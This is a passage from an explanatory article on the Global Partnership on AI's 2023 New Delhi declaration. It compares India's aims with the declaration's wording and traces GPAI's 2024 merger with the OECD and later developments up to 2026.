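At first the public had to rely largely on the account of the minister, Chandrasekhar, who said the declaration would put GPAI "at the front and centre" of shaping AI and its governance. Jain (2023) noted in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* that the text was not yet public. Rajiv Bhatia, a former Indian ambassador, wrote in Gateway House's *New Delhi's quest for AI collaboration* (2023) that he still could not find the text eight days after the meeting.

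The text of GPAI's declaration is more modest than the minister's account. Ministers chose their verbs carefully:

| India's aim | Paragraph | What ministers wrote | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equitable access to computing, data and software | 7 | "We support the intention of India" | Support for an intention |
| GPAI as the leading body for AI | 13 | "We are committed to positioning GPAI as a nodal initiative" | Commitment to a weaker aim |
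| Wider membership | 14 | "We reaffirm our commitment" | Commitment without a target |
| Visibility and use of outputs | 11 | "We are committed to continuing and strengthening our advocacy efforts" | Commitment, with use only "wherever feasible" |
| Closer work between members and experts | 10 | "We commend the efforts" | Praise for work already done |
| Sustainable agriculture | 9 | "We embrace" it | A decision |

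India's most ambitious aim was **equitable access**, which it called "collaborative AI for global partnership". At the IGF session, Singh asked whether members could share computing infrastructure and datasets, and form partnerships between researchers at different institutions. Paic, the head of the secretariat, said that a few large companies did much of the research, the public sector was far behind, and governments spent separately, so they could narrow the gap by pooling resources. Singh also wanted to put what India had learned from its national identity and payment systems into a global repository for other countries to use.

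In paragraph 7, ministers supported India's intention to promote this by "supporting projects", but no government promised processing time, data or money, and ministers set no deadline. They also required any sharing to comply with intellectual property and data protection law. On the summit's first day, Kavita Bhatia had told a panel that equitable computing also depended on who owned the data and whether it could cross borders. The Hindu reported that she expected GPAI's data governance group to take up the question.

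The summit's session on collaborative AI covered large language models as well as sharing between countries. The government's summary, reprinted by India Education Diary, dwells on speech recognition for Indian languages.

**The leading body.** Bhatia's comparison with the WHO was exaggerated, since nearly every country belongs to the WHO, while GPAI had 29 members and could not bind any of them. Ministers settled on calling GPAI "a nodal initiative that plays a key role". In Indian official English a nodal agency is usually the one in charge, but elsewhere a node is one point in a network, so the word may have suited both sides. In the same paragraph, ministers supported more work with the G20, the G7, the OECD and the UN, and wanted to avoid duplicating those bodies' work.

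**Membership.** No country joined GPAI in 2023, and it had the same 29 members in New Delhi as after the Tokyo summit. In October Paic had said that the year's intake was closed and countries could apply again in 2024. Ministers promised to focus on low- and middle-income countries, but only on the basis of "shared values".

The government could point to one smaller step, as Rediff reported that Senegal had joined the Steering Committee. But a GPAI document of June 2024 lists the committee's government members as India, Japan, Serbia, the United Kingdom and the United States, so it is unclear whether Senegal ever took the seat.

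**Visibility and use.** India wanted little here that other members could object to. Paic said some countries had already put the GPAI experts' proposal on detection tools into law. Ministers promised more publicity and, in paragraph 5, committed themselves to adopting relevant projects, which the experts had been asking for. Each government could still choose projects to fit its own priorities.

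**Members and experts**

Ministers praised India, the secretariat and the support centres for the meetings and the Innovation Workshop, but did not promise to hold more of either.

**Agriculture** was India's clearest success. Ministers accepted the theme without reservations. It covered food production, soil, extreme weather and the position of farm workers. It also built on an existing GPAI project. Martinez, the experts' chair, had started that work and recruited the head of a Japanese agricultural agency, who attended the project's meetings every two weeks.

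The ministers' declaration does not include the single global policy that Singh had wanted. In paragraph 3, ministers committed to working on regulations and standards "within our respective jurisdictions". In paragraph 12, they acknowledged GPAI's contribution to the G7, G20 and Bletchley texts but did not try to combine them. When Modi opened the summit, he called for a global framework on the ethical use of AI, and the government counted the call itself among the summit's main outcomes.

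Chandrasekhar suggested that the framework would come later. The minister said members would work out broad principles and guardrails over the next few months, perhaps in a task force, and might then hold a mid-term meeting to discuss them. The declaration does not include this plan.

### The obstacles

When India, as incoming chair, compared GPAI to the WHO, it partly revived an old disagreement about GPAI's role, which the comparison could not resolve. In 2018 Canada and France had wanted a single source of AI policy analysis, modelled on the UN's climate panel. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments should make AI policy elsewhere, in bodies such as the OECD, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. According to *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, many experts joined expecting to advise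 on policy, and the confusion frustrated them and led to "a dearth of useful outputs".

Practical projects also had problems, mainly a lack of money. GPAI had attracted members by telling them that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The centres in Montreal and Paris belonged to the Canadian and French systems, and foreign governments found it almost impossible to pay them. Brookings estimated that a new international body would need at least 5 to 7 million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. In 2024 a member's contribution to GPAI's secretariat was 54,000 euros, so even if all 29 members paid, the secretariat would have received only about 1.6 million euros a year, none of it for computing power.

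Paic's answer was the common fund proposed in Tokyo, along with help from national AI institutes. These could have supported individual projects, but a shared computing service would have needed much more.

China's absence mattered most for the aim of a global consensus. China had signed both the G20 and the Bletchley declarations, but India was proposing to unite these texts in a forum to which China did not belong. According to Brookings, one reason the United States joined GPAI in 2020 was to build a coalition that would isolate China. Chandrasekhar did not propose admitting China. He wanted GPAI to expand to other "like-minded" countries, which made sense for a body based on common values but was hard to reconcile with seeking a global consensus.

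India's domestic position on regulating AI was also unsettled. In April 2023 Vaishnaw told parliament in writing that the government "is not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth" of AI, Deccan Herald reported. Two months later MeitY indicated that it would regulate AI through a planned Digital India Act, according to Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023).

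By December the government was emphasising the laws it already had. When members of parliament asked whether it planned a policy on AI and on global rules, Chandrasekhar cited the new data protection act and existing rules for online platforms in MeitY's *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023). On the international side, he mentioned only India's "leading role" through GPAI.

Singh wanted the global framework to be light and focus on harm to users. A government can support such principles without passing an AI law, so it would be too strong to call this a contradiction. But India had no AI law of its own to offer as a model, and other members were moving in different directions. Rajiv Bhatia contrasted Britain's soft approach with the European Union's planned AI Act and placed the United States somewhere between them.

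### The merger with the OECD's AI work

GPAI had a more immediate problem in December 2023, when the agreement with Canada and France under which the OECD hosted its secretariat was due to expire. Members had spent the year trying to negotiate a replacement and failed, according to the secretariat's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024). They extended the arrangement by six months. When ministers in New Delhi promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity", its secretariat therefore had a host only until 30 June 2024.

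At the same summit they accepted the chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future. Eighteen members took part at first, and the group met five times between January and May. It offered two options: keep GPAI's structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or combine GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI. The Executive Council chose the merger on 7 March and approved the details on 26 June. Ministers then had two days to comment, and silence counted as approval.

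On 3 and 4 July 2024, India hosted the mid-term meeting that Chandrasekhar had suggested, but the main result was a new structure for GPAI. In GPAI's July declaration, ministers announced the merger and reaffirmed the existing OECD and UNESCO recommendations on AI. They did not adopt the new principles and guardrails.

The terms protected India in some ways. All members would take part on an "equal footing", whether or not they belonged to the OECD, and the OECD was arranging for their citizens to be eligible for secretariat jobs. Countries outside the OECD would pay 20,000 euros a year. The partnership also kept the name GPAI. But it would follow OECD procedures and decide by consensus, so a single government could now block a proposal that previously needed only two-thirds of the votes to pass.

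The experts lost some independence too. Governments now had to approve a report before it could carry the GPAI name, and the heads of the experts' groups could speak in the main decision-making body but not vote. India had asked for members and experts to work more closely together, and the merger achieved this partly by giving members more control.

For the rest of 2024, India was also to share the chair of the new Plenary, the partnership's main working body, with Slovakia. Slovakia chaired the OECD's group on AI governance and had not belonged to GPAI before the merger.

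The government presented this as a success. In MeitY's report on the July meeting, which GPAI published, Vaishnaw wrote that the agreement "underscores India's leadership in the global AI discourse". This claim has some basis, because the talks had failed in 2023 and succeeded while India was chair. Brookings also expected the merger to give GPAI steadier funding and a direct route into OECD policy. The merger is harder to reconcile with the aim of an independent body at the centre of world AI governance.

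The merger did less for the Global South than the new membership figures suggest. GPAI had consisted of 28 countries and the European Union. OECD (2024) announced a partnership of 44 countries and said it hoped to attract more developing economies. All 16 new countries were already OECD members, although three of them (Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica) are in Latin America. The number of countries from outside the OECD stayed at six (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore), so their share of the membership fell from about a fifth to about a seventh.

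### What happened to the plan to share resources

MeitY held a session on collaborative AI at the July meeting. The speakers included officials from two Indian ministries, the director of the Montreal centre, an OECD director and executives from Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. They discussed the cost of computing power, the shortage of skills and the gap between rich and poor countries. The ministry said the session was meant to identify "mechanisms to overcome the global AI divide", which suggests that it had no such mechanism yet.

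The meeting produced no pool of computing power or data. In their July declaration, ministers mentioned digital divides and the lack of a level playing field but did not repeat the support they had given India's plan in December.

India did invest in computing power at home. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme worth about 1.25 billion dollars that covers computing, datasets, AI models, skills and startups. Most of the July meeting's public sessions were about this programme, and MeitY called the event the Global IndiaAI Summit.

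The new structure probably made it harder to set up a shared service through GPAI, whose main programme is now largely policy work that governments agree by consensus. The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo run practical projects under a separate "GPAI-associated" label, without funding from the partnership's budget. OECD's *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community's Innovation Workshop* describes 2025 as a "transitional year". That May, the centres brought more than 170 people to Tokyo to design projects, and one of the four themes was the use of AI in the Global South.

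### GPAI in 2026

GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi again on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. MeitY hosted the meeting, and Singapore and South Korea chaired it. Singapore is not in the OECD, so the promise of equal footing had some effect. According to the chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026), ministers praised the success of the partnership "forged at the GPAI New Delhi Summit in July 2024".

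Some of India's aims remained in the work programme. Ministers listed AI in agriculture among the key projects, along with a policy toolkit that GPAI was developing with countries outside its membership. GPAI was also gathering open-source tools for trustworthy AI and contributing to the Trusted AI Commons, a product of the Indian summit. Another project would provide live data on computing capacity, which could help identify who lacks computing power, but the project would not supply any.

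Malta and Saudi Arabia joined at the February meeting, the first new members since the merger. GPAI now has 46 member countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Both newcomers are high-income countries, so the December 2023 promise to focus on poorer ones has not yet brought in any.

GPAI also has competition for the role India wanted it to play. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes as a forum for global AI governance. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists two GPAI members among the founders, Brazil and Serbia. Serbia followed India as GPAI chair.
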